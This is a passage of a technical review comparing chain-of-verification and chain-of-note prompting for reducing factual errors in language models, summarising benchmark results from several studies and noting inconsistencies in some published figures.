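Llama answered about 70% of the checking questions on the Wikidata lists correctly, yet about two thirds of the names in the revised lists were wrong, mainly because only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right. If 70% of checks were correct for right and wrong names alike, and every incorrect check on a wrong name confirmed it, the model would keep 23 of the 33 right names in the drafts and about 50 of the 165 wrong ones, for a precision of 32%.

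That estimate is pessimistic, because a failed check can also name some third city, which would still give the model grounds to drop the wrong name. But factored verification reached only 32% and two-step verification 36%. Either the failed checks often repeated the draft's error, or the model kept some contradicted names when it revised the list.

### Short questions with several answers

The third test was a 418-question, closed-book version of MultiSpanQA, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each question has several separate answers of up to three tokens each, such as an inventor's name and a year.

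| Llama 65B prompt | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| CoVe, joint | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| CoVe, factored | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Recall rose here, so the model must have added right answers as well as deleting wrong ones. The kind of question probably explains the difference. If a draft gives the wrong year for an invention and the model is asked for the year again, the new answer can replace the old one. If a check on a list of politicians shows that one of them was born elsewhere, the model has a reason to remove that name, but the check doesn't supply another.

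### Biographies

In the last test, Llama 65B wrote biographies, and an automatic checker computed their FActScore. The values in the last two columns below are approximate because they were calculated by multiplying the score by the average number of facts.

| Model and prompt | FActScore | Facts per biography | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B, few-shot | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
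| Llama 65B, CoVe joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Llama 65B, CoVe factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Llama 65B, CoVe factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 58.7 | 34.7 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 45.3 | 15.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| GPT-3 with InstructGPT, CoVe factor+revise | 68.6 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

The factor+revise variant halved the number of unsupported facts and lost only about half a supported fact per biography. It also kept more supported facts and fewer unsupported ones than factored verification, so its extra comparison step seems to be worth the additional calls.

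Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that Llama 65B with chain-of-verification outscored ChatGPT on the share of facts in its biographies that Wikipedia supports. But ChatGPT's biographies were almost three times as long and contained more than twice as many supported facts, along with about four times as many unsupported ones. Which model's biographies are better depends on whether the reader minds errors more than omissions.

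Much of the difference in length comes from the prompts, because a model given short example biographies writes short ones. Length alone has little effect on the score, though. Cutting the long biographies of another model, Llama 2 70B Chat, to ten sentences raised its FActScore only from 41.3 to 42.7.

Choosing what to delete has a much larger effect. The researchers also ran SelfCheckGPT on GPT-3's biographies. It removes sentences that disagree with other texts sampled from the model. At its strictest setting, one version reached a FActScore of 76.5, compared with 68.6 for chain-of-verification, but left only 3.0 facts per biography, about 2.3 of them supported. At the settings chosen for the main comparison, two versions scored 60.6 and 61.7 with about six facts per biography. Chain-of-verification kept more facts and still scored higher, which is better evidence for it than the comparison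 with ChatGPT.

Scores improved for both well-known and obscure people, but the search-based system PerplexityAI still scored higher on the most obscure ones, as one would expect if Llama's weights lacked the facts.

### How much the type of question matters

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared three kinds of checking question on the category lists. The simplest inserted each name into a fixed template, "Does X answer the question?" The model wrote the other two kinds itself, one as yes/no questions and the other as open questions.

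| Checking questions | Precision, joint | Precision, factored |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Open questions had an advantage only when the model answered them without seeing the draft. That makes sense, since leaving a claim out of the question achieves little if the claim is already in the prompt. But the factored lists contained only about 110 names, so the lead of 0.03 over yes/no questions amounts to three or four names. The general evidence that models lean towards "yes" or "no" is a stronger reason to prefer open questions than this result.

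### The chain-of-thought comparison

The paper also tested zero-shot chain-of-thought, but on Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. Adding "Let's think step by step" did not improve the model's score on any of the four tasks.

| Test | Llama 2 70B Chat, zero-shot | Llama 2 70B Chat, zero-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, precision | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Category lists, precision | 0.05 | 0.03 |
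| MultiSpanQA, F1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Biographies, FActScore | 41.3 | 41.1 |

The instruction lengthened the model's lists on the Wikidata questions from about 4.5 names to 9.7. Correct names rose from 0.55 to 0.75 per question, but wrong ones rose from 3.93 to 8.92. The instruction shortened biographies from 64.9 facts to 49.0, and the share of supported facts barely changed.

Some of the low scores may come from formatting. Llama 2 Chat tended to add extra text to its answers, so the researchers told it to list only the answers, separated by commas, and used a program to extract names from the output. That instruction conflicts with an instruction to think step by step. If the program also read the reasoning, it would have counted names that the model mentioned and then rejected.

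The MultiSpanQA results show the same pattern. Llama 2 Chat without chain-of-thought found slightly more of the right answers than Llama 65B with worked examples, with a recall of 0.40 against 0.38. But it also wrote much more text that wasn't part of the right answers, so its precision was only 0.13, against 0.40 for Llama 65B.

Chain-of-verification and chain-of-thought were not tested under the same conditions in this paper. Chain-of-verification ran on Llama 65B with worked examples, while chain-of-thought ran on a different model without any. Llama 65B already scored higher than the other model on all four tasks without either scheme, so the gap in Wikidata precision (0.36 for chain-of-verification, 0.08 for chain-of-thought) combines the effects of the scheme, the model and the examples. A fair test would have run chain-of-thought on Llama 65B too, with worked examples that reason before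 listing names.

The experiment does show that one zero-shot instruction failed to help one chat model with these tasks. In the 2023 version of the paper, Dhuliawala and colleagues went further and wrote that chain-of-thought "seems less appropriate" for reducing factual errors. The 2024 version omits that sentence and specifies that the result concerns zero-shot prompting.

### Checking a summary one claim at a time

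A test on ChatGPT comes closer to an equal comparison, although the task was to detect errors rather than avoid them. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) describe the method they developed at the company Elicit as effectively the same as chain-of-verification. A model splits a summary into claims and checks each one separately against the source document. The method then multiplies the probabilities that each claim is correct and flags the summary if the product is too low. ChatGPT's token probabilities were not available, so each of its verdicts counted as 0 or 1, and one rejected claim was enough to flag the summary.

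They tested it on 4,000 items from the first HaluEval benchmark, which pairs each document with a faithful summary and one that contains a subtle error. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| Chain-of-thought | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| All claims checked in one prompt | 63.3% | not tested |
| Each claim checked in its own prompt | 71.2% | 76.2% |

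For ChatGPT, the last two rows are the most useful to compare. Both methods split the summary into claims, but checking each claim in a separate prompt added 8 points, consistent with the advantage of factored over joint verification in Dhuliawala and colleagues' tests. ChatGPT also reasoned step by step within each check, so the best method combined the two schemes.

The first two ChatGPT figures come from the earlier HaluEval paper. George and Stuhlmüller got 59.9% when they reran the few-shot prompt on their own sample, so the difference in source probably matters little. GPT-4 gained only 0.7 points over chain-of-thought, which is within the margin of error. Its few-shot score of 30.9% is far below chance, and George and Stuhlmüller suspect a problem with that prompt. A stronger model may keep several claims apart within a single chain of thought, in which case separate prompts would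 add little.

These results don't carry over directly to closed-book answers. The model had the source document during every check, so it had to read accurately but didn't have to recall facts. George and Stuhlmüller also counted a claim as an error if the document did not support it, even if it was true.

They then used the checks to correct summaries. Four models each answered 200 research questions by summarising the abstracts of eight papers, then revised their summaries using criticism of individual sentences. The average number of reported errors per summary fell from 1.26 to 0.69 for GPT-4 and from 0.93 to 0.74 for ChatGPT. However, the same kind of check supplied the criticism and counted the remaining errors, so a revision could reduce the error count without becoming more accurate. The researchers reviewed about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts themselves and agreed with all the "supported"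 verdicts but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones.

### The dispute over self-correction

Simpler ways of asking a model to correct itself have a poor record. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to improve its first answer using only its own abilities. They found that models struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes did worse afterwards. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes their results in stronger terms, reporting that performance dropped on every benchmark.

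Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed research on self-correction up to May 2024 and found that many of the reported successes depended on unfair conditions. Some methods used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which protected right answers from being changed. Others began with a needlessly weak prompt. The original tests of Self-Refine, for example, included wrong labels in some of the examples for the first answer but not in those for the correction. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown a prompted model reliably correcting itself on general tasks under fair conditions.

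They made an exception for chain-of-verification because checking the names in a list one by one is much easier for a model than producing the list. In their view, the main obstacle to self-correction is getting reliable criticism, since models can usually improve an answer once they have it. Chain-of-verification gets its criticism by asking the model factual questions rather than asking whether its draft is right.

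George and Stuhlmüller's experiment supports this distinction. When they asked GPT-4 to find the false claims in its own summary and then revise it, the number of detected errors rose from 1.55 to 2.13, whereas criticism based on separate checks lowered it from a starting figure of 1.26. Because the starting figures differ, the sizes of the two changes aren't directly comparable.

The exception is narrow, however. Kamoi and colleagues warn that many real tasks cannot be broken down this way. The steps of a proof or a calculation depend on one another, and checking a step can be as hard as working it out. They also want researchers who claim that self-correction gives a better final answer to compare it with methods that use similar amounts of computation. Dhuliawala and colleagues did this for biographies, but on the lists and MultiSpanQA they compared several model calls with a single call.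 A first prompt that asked only for names the model was sure of might have removed some of the same errors with much less computation.

### Newer models and reasoning problems

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tests factored chain-of-verification on eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and gpt-oss families. Each draft was an ordinary chain-of-thought solution. The researchers also ran Self-Refine for up to ten rounds. The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight models.

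| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought | With CoVe | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 (competition maths) | 39.1% | 45.0% | 42.2% |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 18.4% | 24.6% | 22.0% |
| MATH, hardest level | 33.1% | 35.4% | 34.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.6% | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| MathQA (word problems) | 70.9% | 62.9% | 68.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 78.6% | 75.6% | 77.4% |

Chain-of-verification helped on competition maths, where most first answers were wrong. It lowered accuracy for seven of the eight models on MathQA and for five on CommonsenseQA, two sets where most first answers were right. A faulty check does harm only when it makes a correct answer wrong, so the risk grows as first answers improve.

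Self-Refine, which only asks the model to look for errors in its own solution, did less harm on those two sets, which suggests that separate checks are not always safer. One likely reason is that Self-Refine keeps the first answer when the model finds no error, whereas chain-of-verification writes a new solution every time. A version of chain-of-verification that rewrote only the answers its checks contradicted might lose fewer correct ones.

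The averages also hide large differences between models. The largest, gpt-oss-120b, improved on all six benchmarks, by between 1 and 12 points. Llama 3.1 70B, the next largest, got worse on five of them. Each model's score on each benchmark comes from 100 problems, or 40 for AMC23, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The first solutions also had a limit of 2,048 tokens, which may have cut some off. In those cases, the gain would come from a second attempt and not from the checks.

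None of these benchmarks closely resembles the task of listing politicians. CommonsenseQA comes closest to testing general knowledge, and even there the planning prompt told the model that it had solved "a math problem". The results suggest that chain-of-verification should not be used on every kind of question, but they provide little evidence about whether newer models still benefit from it on lists and biographies.

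The same researchers also developed a correction method and used it to measure how well models judge their own solutions. With a single check, the models flagged 68.3% of their wrong answers but also about a third of their right ones. By the end of the process, they had changed 10.9% of the initially right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. At those rates, a model that started with 70 right answers out of 100 would lose about eight and gain about two.

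When all nine checks had to reject an answer before it was flagged, the models kept 94.6% of the right answers but flagged only 34.7% of the wrong ones. Requiring more votes made the models less likely to reject an answer, but not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### An effect on creativity

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* that chain-of-verification made models' writing less predictable. They had expected the opposite, since the method removes doubtful statements. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on programming problems that forbid certain techniques, and some of the same models on stories that have to meet up to 39 requirements.

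One study distinguished divergent creativity (producing unusual ideas) from convergent creativity (solving the task within its limits). It measured divergent creativity in programming as the share of techniques in a solution that did not appear in a collection of human solutions, and in stories as the variety of word sequences. Chain-of-verification raised the programming measure by up to about 12.5% for the smallest Llama model and by 2 to 4% for two mid-sized models, while Mistral's results ranged from a small loss to a small gain. On stories, it raised the measure by roughly 5 to 8% for the Llama models and 2% for Mistral. Convergent creativity hardly changed.

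Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questions lead the model to explore alternatives, but they did not test this explanation. Any procedure that makes a model rewrite its work might have a similar effect. The programming measure also counts unusual techniques even if the program fails. Because the researchers did not measure factual accuracy, the study doesn't show that the same model became both more accurate and more inventive.

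### Adding a search engine

In *Retrieving, Rethinking and Revising*, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) built CoV-RAG, a system related to the search-based extension that Dhuliawala and colleagues had suggested. Unlike the original chain-of-verification method, CoV-RAG uses a model that is trained to do the checking instead of only prompted to, and the model judges its answer as a whole instead of asking a separate question about each fact.

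CoV-RAG retrieves five passages and writes an answer from them. The model then scores the relevance of the passages and several qualities of the answer, including correctness and citations, and decides whether the answer is acceptable. If it isn't, the model rewrites the question, searches again and writes a new answer from the new passages.

This can correct an error that checking against the first passages would miss. In one of their examples, a user asks who won a television cooking contest. The search returns a passage about the final that mentions one of the two finalists, and the model wrongly names her as the winner. Rereading that passage would not reveal who won, but a clearer search might.

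The training data combined ordinary questions and answers with examples of good and bad answers that GPT-4 had scored. He et al. compared CoV-RAG with WebGLM, an earlier search-based system, after training both versions from the same underlying models. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of factual questions.

| Underlying model | WebGLM | CoV-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 71.0% | 72.2% |
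| Vicuna-13B | 71.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.8% | 75.1% |

ChatGPT, using the same search system without the added checking, scored 71.1%, so the extra training put Vicuna-13B ahead of a model that had been clearly more reliable in closed-book tests. Some of the improvement came from training rather than from searching again. A version of CoV-RAG that answered after a single search, with no check, also did better than WebGLM, and its only advantage was that it had been trained on examples of bad answers with the reasons they were bad.

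## Chain-of-note: writing notes on retrieved documents

A search can return documents that lack the answer or contain a wrong one, and these can cause a model to miss a question it would have answered correctly without them. The notes in chain-of-note are meant to help the model use the good documents and disregard the rest. Yu and colleagues describe both an instruction that any chat model can follow and a small model trained to write notes, and results for one are weak evidence of how well the other works.

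### How documents mislead a model

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, measured how much different kinds of document harm a model's answers. They took 3,000 questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and WebQ (questions collected from Google's search suggestions). The model always received one passage containing the right answer. In three of the four conditions, it also received a second passage that was off-topic, related to the question but missing the answer, or false. The researchers made the false passages by replacing the right answer in a good passage with a wrong one.

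| Exact match | Right passage alone | With an off-topic passage | With a related, unhelpful passage | With a false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60.5% | 60.3% | 56.9% | 54.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.6% | 55.1% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.0% | 49.5% | 48.0% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.8% | 42.9% | 39.7% | 38.4% |

Off-topic text hardly affected ChatGPT, but it lowered the smallest Llama model's score by 9 points. Related passages lowered the scores of every model in the table further. In both cases, the right answer was still in the prompt. Related passages are also the more realistic problem, because a search system ranks documents by similarity to the question, so the wrong documents it returns tend to look relevant.

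When the right answer is missing, unhelpful documents can make a model less accurate than it would be with no documents. In *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024) replaced the right documents with similar but unhelpful ones in steps of 20 percentage points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, retrieval began to beat answering without documents at 60% of the right documents on Natural Questions, and only with all of them on TriviaQA. Many TriviaQA questions concern well-known facts, such as who won Super Bowl XX, so a model that can already answer them gains little from a search.

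Even a good document can lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. The three models that Zhao, Shao and colleagues tested answered 2.4 to 6.9% of all questions correctly without documents but incorrectly with all the right documents in the prompt. One question was when the Indian Institute of Science received its current name. The model correctly answered 1909 from memory. It answered 1958 when given a passage that listed 1909 as the year the institute was founded and 1958 as the year it gained university status.

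### From documents to notes to an answer

Let *x* be the question, *d*₁ to *d*ₖ the retrieved documents and *y* the answer. An ordinary retrieval-augmented model goes straight from the documents to the answer, while chain-of-note adds a note *n* for each document:

ordinary: (*x*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ) → *y*

chain-of-note: (*x*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ) → (*n*₁, …, *n*ₖ, *y*)

Yu and colleagues used five Wikipedia passages per question. The model writes the notes and the answer in a single reply, so the answer depends on the notes, just as a chain-of-thought answer depends on its reasoning steps. Unlike factored verification, which removes the draft from the prompt, chain-of-note keeps every passage in the prompt, so a passage can still influence the answer after the model has labeled it irrelevant.

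The design distinguishes three cases:

- **A document answers the question.** The model records the answer in its note and repeats it at the end.
- **A document helps without giving the answer.** The model combines the useful context with its parametric knowledge.
- **Nothing helps.** The model answers from parametric knowledge if it can, and otherwise replies "unknown".

In one of the paper's examples, the question is when the last Summer Olympics in the USA took place. The first retrieved passage describes Chicago's bid for the 2016 Games and gives the proposed dates. The second says that the most recent Summer Games in the United States were in 1996 and that Los Angeles will host in 2028. The ordinary retrieval-augmented model answered 2016. The model trained to write notes noted that the first passage discusses a bid without mentioning whether it succeeded and that the second confirms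 1996, then answered 1996.

To write the note, the model had to describe what the date in the first passage referred to. The ordinary model only had to produce a year, and 2016 was a recent year in a passage about the Summer Olympics and an American city.

In a second example, the models were asked which language the first winner of the Jnanpith Award, an Indian literary prize, wrote in. The ordinary model gave the winner's name, G. Sankara Kurup, instead of the language. The note-writing model took the name from one passage and the language, Malayalam, from another. Its notes also date the award first to 1965 and then to 1966. This did not affect the answer, but it shows that a model can write down a conflict between two passages without flagging it.

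### One name for two methods

The zero-shot instruction has five steps. It tells the model to:

1. read the question and five Wikipedia passages;
2. write notes summarising their key points;
3. discuss how relevant the passages are to the question;
4. answer briefly from the passages if some of them are relevant;
5. answer directly, without considering the passages, if none of them is.

The instructions do not include the word "unknown". When no passage helps, the fifth step tells the model to answer from parametric knowledge, even if it has none that is relevant. A model that follows this step will therefore guess in the case where the design calls for it to abstain. Implementing the third case in full requires adding a line that permits the model to decline.

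The fine-tuned version learned from examples to decline questions. Yu and colleagues gave a stronger OpenAI model 10,000 questions from the Natural Questions training set, along with instructions and examples of the three cases, and had it write notes and answers. They checked a small sample by hand, then trained Llama 2 7B on the results. Its prompt contained the same five steps, so any tendency to reply "unknown" came from the training rather than the instruction.

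Notes are much longer than answers, which caused a problem in training. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make each token of the target text more probable, so if the notes have 300 tokens and the answer has 5, less than 2% of the training signal concerns the answer. In early trials, this lowered the quality of the answers and slowed training. The researchers therefore trained on the notes and answer together half the time, and on the answer alone the other half.

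For comparison, the researchers trained two other Llama 2 7B models on the same questions, one to answer without documents and one to answer with documents but no notes. This is a fairer test than comparing a trained model with an untrained one. However, only the note-writing model learned from a much stronger model's explanations, which could account for part of its advantage. Training another model on the stronger model's ordinary chains of thought would have separated the effect of writing notes from that of learning from a stronger model.

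Later users have often adopted only the prompt. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, packaged the method of Yu and colleagues as a template that searches Wikipedia and prompts Claude 3 Sonnet, with no fine-tuning. A baseline labelled "chain-of-note" may therefore be quite different from the fine-tuned model that produced most of the original results.

### The instruction on GPT-4

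Yu and colleagues added the GPT-4 test after the first version of their paper. In it, they compared the chain-of-note instruction with a plain request for a brief answer and with an instruction to think step by step.

| GPT-4 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No documents | 61.5% |
| Documents, plain prompt | 63.1% |
| Documents, chain-of-thought | 64.4% |
| Documents, chain-of-note | 65.7% |

Chain-of-note gained 2.6 points over the plain prompt, and chain-of-thought gained half as much. On TriviaQA, adding the retrieved documents lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 74.2% to 70.6%, and chain-of-note raised it to 74.6%. The notes therefore mainly reversed the loss caused by the documents, leaving GPT-4 only 0.4 points more accurate on that dataset than it was without search.

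The remaining 1.3-point difference between chain-of-note and chain-of-thought may not come from the notes. Only the chain-of-note instruction explicitly allows GPT-4 to ignore the passages. That permission alone could restore many correct answers that GPT-4 can give without the passages. Adding only the fifth step to a plain prompt would test this.

The looser scoring rule used for GPT-4, which accepts a right answer anywhere in the reply, may also have influenced the results. If the scoring included the notes as well as the conclusion, GPT-4 could have scored a point by summarising a passage that contained the right answer, even if it then chose a wrong one. Chain-of-thought replies would have had a similar advantage over the short replies to the plain prompt, but probably a smaller one, because they did not have to summarise every passage.

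### The fine-tuned model and irrelevant documents

On the full test sets, notes raised the exact-match score of Llama 2 7B from 47.4% to 48.9% on Natural Questions, from 74.9% to 76.3% on TriviaQA and from 29.6% to 32.3% on WebQ. Yu and colleagues report averages of 48.49% without notes and 50.46% with them, but the three scores actually average 50.63% and 52.51%. Their average without documents should also be 40.10%, not 35.98%. Including their fourth dataset, RealTimeQA, would not explain the mismatch, because its scores of around 15% would make the averages much lower. The corrected average gain is 1.9 points, close to the printed 2.0.

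On Natural Questions, writing notes helped more when the search found no relevant document (a gain of 2.3 points) than when it found one (1.2 points). But the search found a relevant document for about 74% of the questions, so those questions still account for roughly 60% of the total gain. Much of the benefit in ordinary use must therefore come from the model reading relevant documents better.

To study the effect of irrelevant documents directly, the researchers kept only questions for which the search had found a relevant passage, and controlled how many of the five passages were relevant. The irrelevant passages were high-ranking search results, so they resembled the question. The figures are exact match scores averaged over the three datasets.

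| Irrelevant passages out of five | Without notes | With notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.72% | 47.66% | 7.94 |
| 4 | 54.52% | 57.70% | 3.18 |
| 3 | 58.96% | 61.16% | 2.20 |
| 2 | 61.19% | 63.26% | 2.07 |
| 1 | 62.96% | 65.74% | 2.78 |
| 0 | 64.93% | 67.65% | 2.72 |

These averages do match the figures in their columns. The gain is by far the largest when every passage is irrelevant, but it does not shrink steadily as the passages improve. It is still between 2 and 3 points when all five are relevant and there is nothing to filter out.

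One figure behind the first row looks doubtful. The model without notes scores 29.58% on WebQ both with only irrelevant passages and on the full test set, where most questions had a relevant passage. One of the two scores may be a copying error. With only irrelevant passages, notes added 7.55 points on Natural Questions and 9.00 on TriviaQA, so the large gain does not depend on WebQ.

The model trained to answer without documents scored 50.31% on these questions. With five irrelevant passages, the ordinary retrieval-augmented model scored about 10.6 points lower. Adding notes recovered three quarters of that loss, but the model with notes still did slightly worse than the one without documents.

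The same figures give a rough idea of how reliable a search must be to be worthwhile. Suppose that for each question the search returns either five relevant passages or five irrelevant ones. Let *b* be the score without documents, *g* the score with relevant passages and *n* the score with irrelevant ones. Retrieval breaks even when the share of successful searches is

*r* = (*b* − *n*) / (*g* − *n*)

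Without notes, this is (50.31 − 39.72) / (64.93 − 39.72), or 42%. With notes, it is (50.31 − 47.66) / (67.65 − 47.66), or 13%. Real searches return a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages, and one relevant passage among five was enough to beat answering without documents. The calculation still shows that notes are most valuable with a search system that often fails completely.

This protection slows the model down. On eight A100 graphics processors, the average decoding time per question rose almost twentyfold, from 0.61 seconds to 12.02, because the model had to write five notes before a short answer. A hybrid version, trained both with and without notes so that it could answer directly, took 0.61 seconds. It was slightly less robust than the full version but did better than the ordinary model at every level of noise. Some of the benefit therefore comes from training on notes and remains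 when the model answers without writing them. A prompt cannot reproduce this effect because it does not change the model's weights.

### Learning to say "unknown"

Yu and colleagues used RealTimeQA, a set of questions about current events, to test what the model does when neither its weights nor the documents contain the answer. Some answers stay the same over time, so the model can still get a few questions right. The table shows the results from the first version of the paper. The last column covers replies that were neither an exact match nor a refusal.

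| Documents | Method | Exact match | Declined | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related but unhelpful | Without notes | 15.62% | 6.07% | 78.3% |
| Related but unhelpful | With notes | 15.72% | 12.95% | 71.3% |
| Random | Without notes | 14.52% | 7.16% | 78.3% |
| Random | With notes | 15.53% | 17.65% | 66.8% |

The abstract of that version lists a rise of 10.5 points in the rejection rate, which in the table is the result for passages drawn at random from Wikipedia. The rise was 6.9 points for passages returned by a search system. The smaller figure is a better guide to ordinary use, because a real search seldom returns random text.

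In both conditions, the model declined more often without losing any exact matches, so the extra refusals seem to have replaced wrong answers. But even with notes, the model gave a non-matching answer to about 70% of the questions. Some of those answers may have been correct but worded differently from the reference answer, though most were probably guesses.

The second version of the paper prints different results. In its table, the rejection rate rises from 6.1% to 15.0% and exact match falls from 15.6% to 13.7%. That is a rise of 8.9 points in the rejection rate, but the text still gives it as more than 10.5. The two new figures may be a misprint. The first version's figures round to 15.7% for exact match and 13.0% for the rejection rate, and swapping the 5 and the 3 produces the new pair, while the F1 score is unchanged at 20.3%. If this is a misprint, the notes did not lower exact match.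 With either pair, 71.3% of answers were neither matches nor refusals.

The versions also differ on which model wrote the training notes. It is ChatGPT in the first and GPT-4 in the second, but the Llama 2 results on the three main datasets are identical in both. New training notes should have changed the scores at least slightly, so the researchers may have corrected the description without repeating the experiment. The abstract of the version published at the EMNLP conference in 2024 also credits GPT-4. In it, Yu and colleagues report training OPT, an older family of open models, as well as Llama 2, and no longer mention the 10.5 points.

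### An independent comparison

Zhao, Shao and colleagues tested chain-of-note as a prompt alongside seven other prompting methods, using 2,000 questions from each of three datasets. Their models included GPT-3.5-Turbo, a ChatGPT model. They did not test Vicuna, but they did test Llama 2 13B, which is the same size and from a related family. Every method received retrieved documents, and a response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

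| Model and prompt | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain | 54.3% | 81.8% | 42.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, zero-shot CoT | 53.1% | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, chain-of-note | 55.3% | 78.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 60.2% | 84.1% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot CoT | 61.1% | 84.1% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, chain-of-note | 56.1% | 85.4% | 49.5% |
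| Llama 2 13B, plain | 55.9% | 82.5% | 44.3% |
| Llama 2 13B, zero-shot CoT | 54.2% | 81.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, chain-of-note | 48.2% | 76.0% | 30.3% |

Chain-of-note lowered each GPT model's accuracy by an average of 0.9 points across the three datasets. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so most of the individual changes are too small to interpret. The largest changes were losses of 3.0 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo on TriviaQA and 4.1 points for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. The TriviaQA loss is unexpected, given that notes raised GPT-4's accuracy on that dataset by 4 points.

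Llama 2 13B lost 6 to 14 points. No prompting method in the test improved on the plain prompt for this model, but zero-shot chain-of-thought lowered its scores by less than 2 points on each dataset. A model of that size may be unable to follow the five-step instruction without training. Zhao, Shao and colleagues extracted the answers with a program that required a fixed format, so formatting failures could also explain some of the losses. The success of the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model is no reason to expect similar success from prompting a similar model without fine-tuning.

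Zhao, Shao and colleagues suggest that prompting adds little here because the task is mostly to find a fact in a text, which takes little reasoning. They also found that prompting methods tend to help a model solve some new questions but make it fail on others it had answered correctly before, so a difference near zero can hide a fair number of changes.

The conflict with the GPT-4 results is hard to resolve because the models, the search system and the details of the prompts all differed. A better search would return fewer irrelevant passages, so taking notes to filter them would help less. GPT-4 may also have judged relevance more reliably than the smaller models. The independent test covered more models, but none released after 2024, and a reasoning model may already compare its documents at length without being told to take notes.

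### When a relevant document is false

Chain-of-note has the model judge whether a passage is relevant, but a relevant passage can still be false. If a passage gives the wrong year for an election, a model taking careful notes will record that year, and the fourth step of the instruction then tells it to answer from its notes. Yu and colleagues suggest that notes help a model resolve contradictions between documents, but their noise tests used passages that lacked the answer, not passages with deliberately false answers.

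False passages were already a problem for the models of 2023. *Why So Gullible?* (2023) altered retrieved documents so that they contradicted each other, and found that an early GPT-3.5 model was highly susceptible to these conflicts. In tests by Fang and colleagues, a false passage did the most damage to every untrained model, including ChatGPT, even when a passage with the right answer was also provided.

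Later models still have this problem. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) introduced RAGuard, a fact-checking test in which each claim is either true or false and some of the documents are misleading. Retrieval lowered the accuracy of every model tested, and five documents were often worse than one, especially for stronger models such as Claude and DeepSeek. When the models received only the misleading documents, accuracy fell by an average of 46.5%. Every model then scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the documents were leading the models to wrong answers.

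The same test included Corrective RAG, a method that assesses the quality of retrieved documents before using them. It could detect problems with the documents but was still misled by them. Chain-of-note may have the same weakness because it relies on a similar assessment. A model can recognise an off-topic passage by comparing it with the question, but to recognise a false one it needs outside knowledge or another document for comparison.

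*RAG-Stress* (2026) isolates the cases in which a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. It first asks questions without documents and keeps the correct answers, then adds a document supporting a wrong answer and checks whether the model adopts it. Across fifteen systems and three datasets, the switch rate was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points higher with a strict instruction to give the documents priority than with a softer one. The study found no clear evidence that the strict instruction also corrected more wrong answers. On average, models adopted the false document's answer most often when that document came last and least often when it was in the middle.

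These results make the wording of a chain-of-note prompt important. "Answer based on the passages" gives the documents priority over the model's own knowledge, but a prompt can instead allow the model to weigh the two against each other. The original instruction allows the model to set the passages aside only if none is relevant, so the model may not reject a relevant passage that contradicts a fact it holds with high confidence.

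Overall accuracy can hide the harm done by false documents. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If good documents correct 15 of its 40 errors and false ones overturn 15 of its 60 correct answers, its accuracy is still 60%, as if the documents had no effect. *RAG-Stress* recommends reporting separately how many questions the model answered correctly before seeing the documents, how often it adopted a false answer, and how its answers changed between clean and altered documents.

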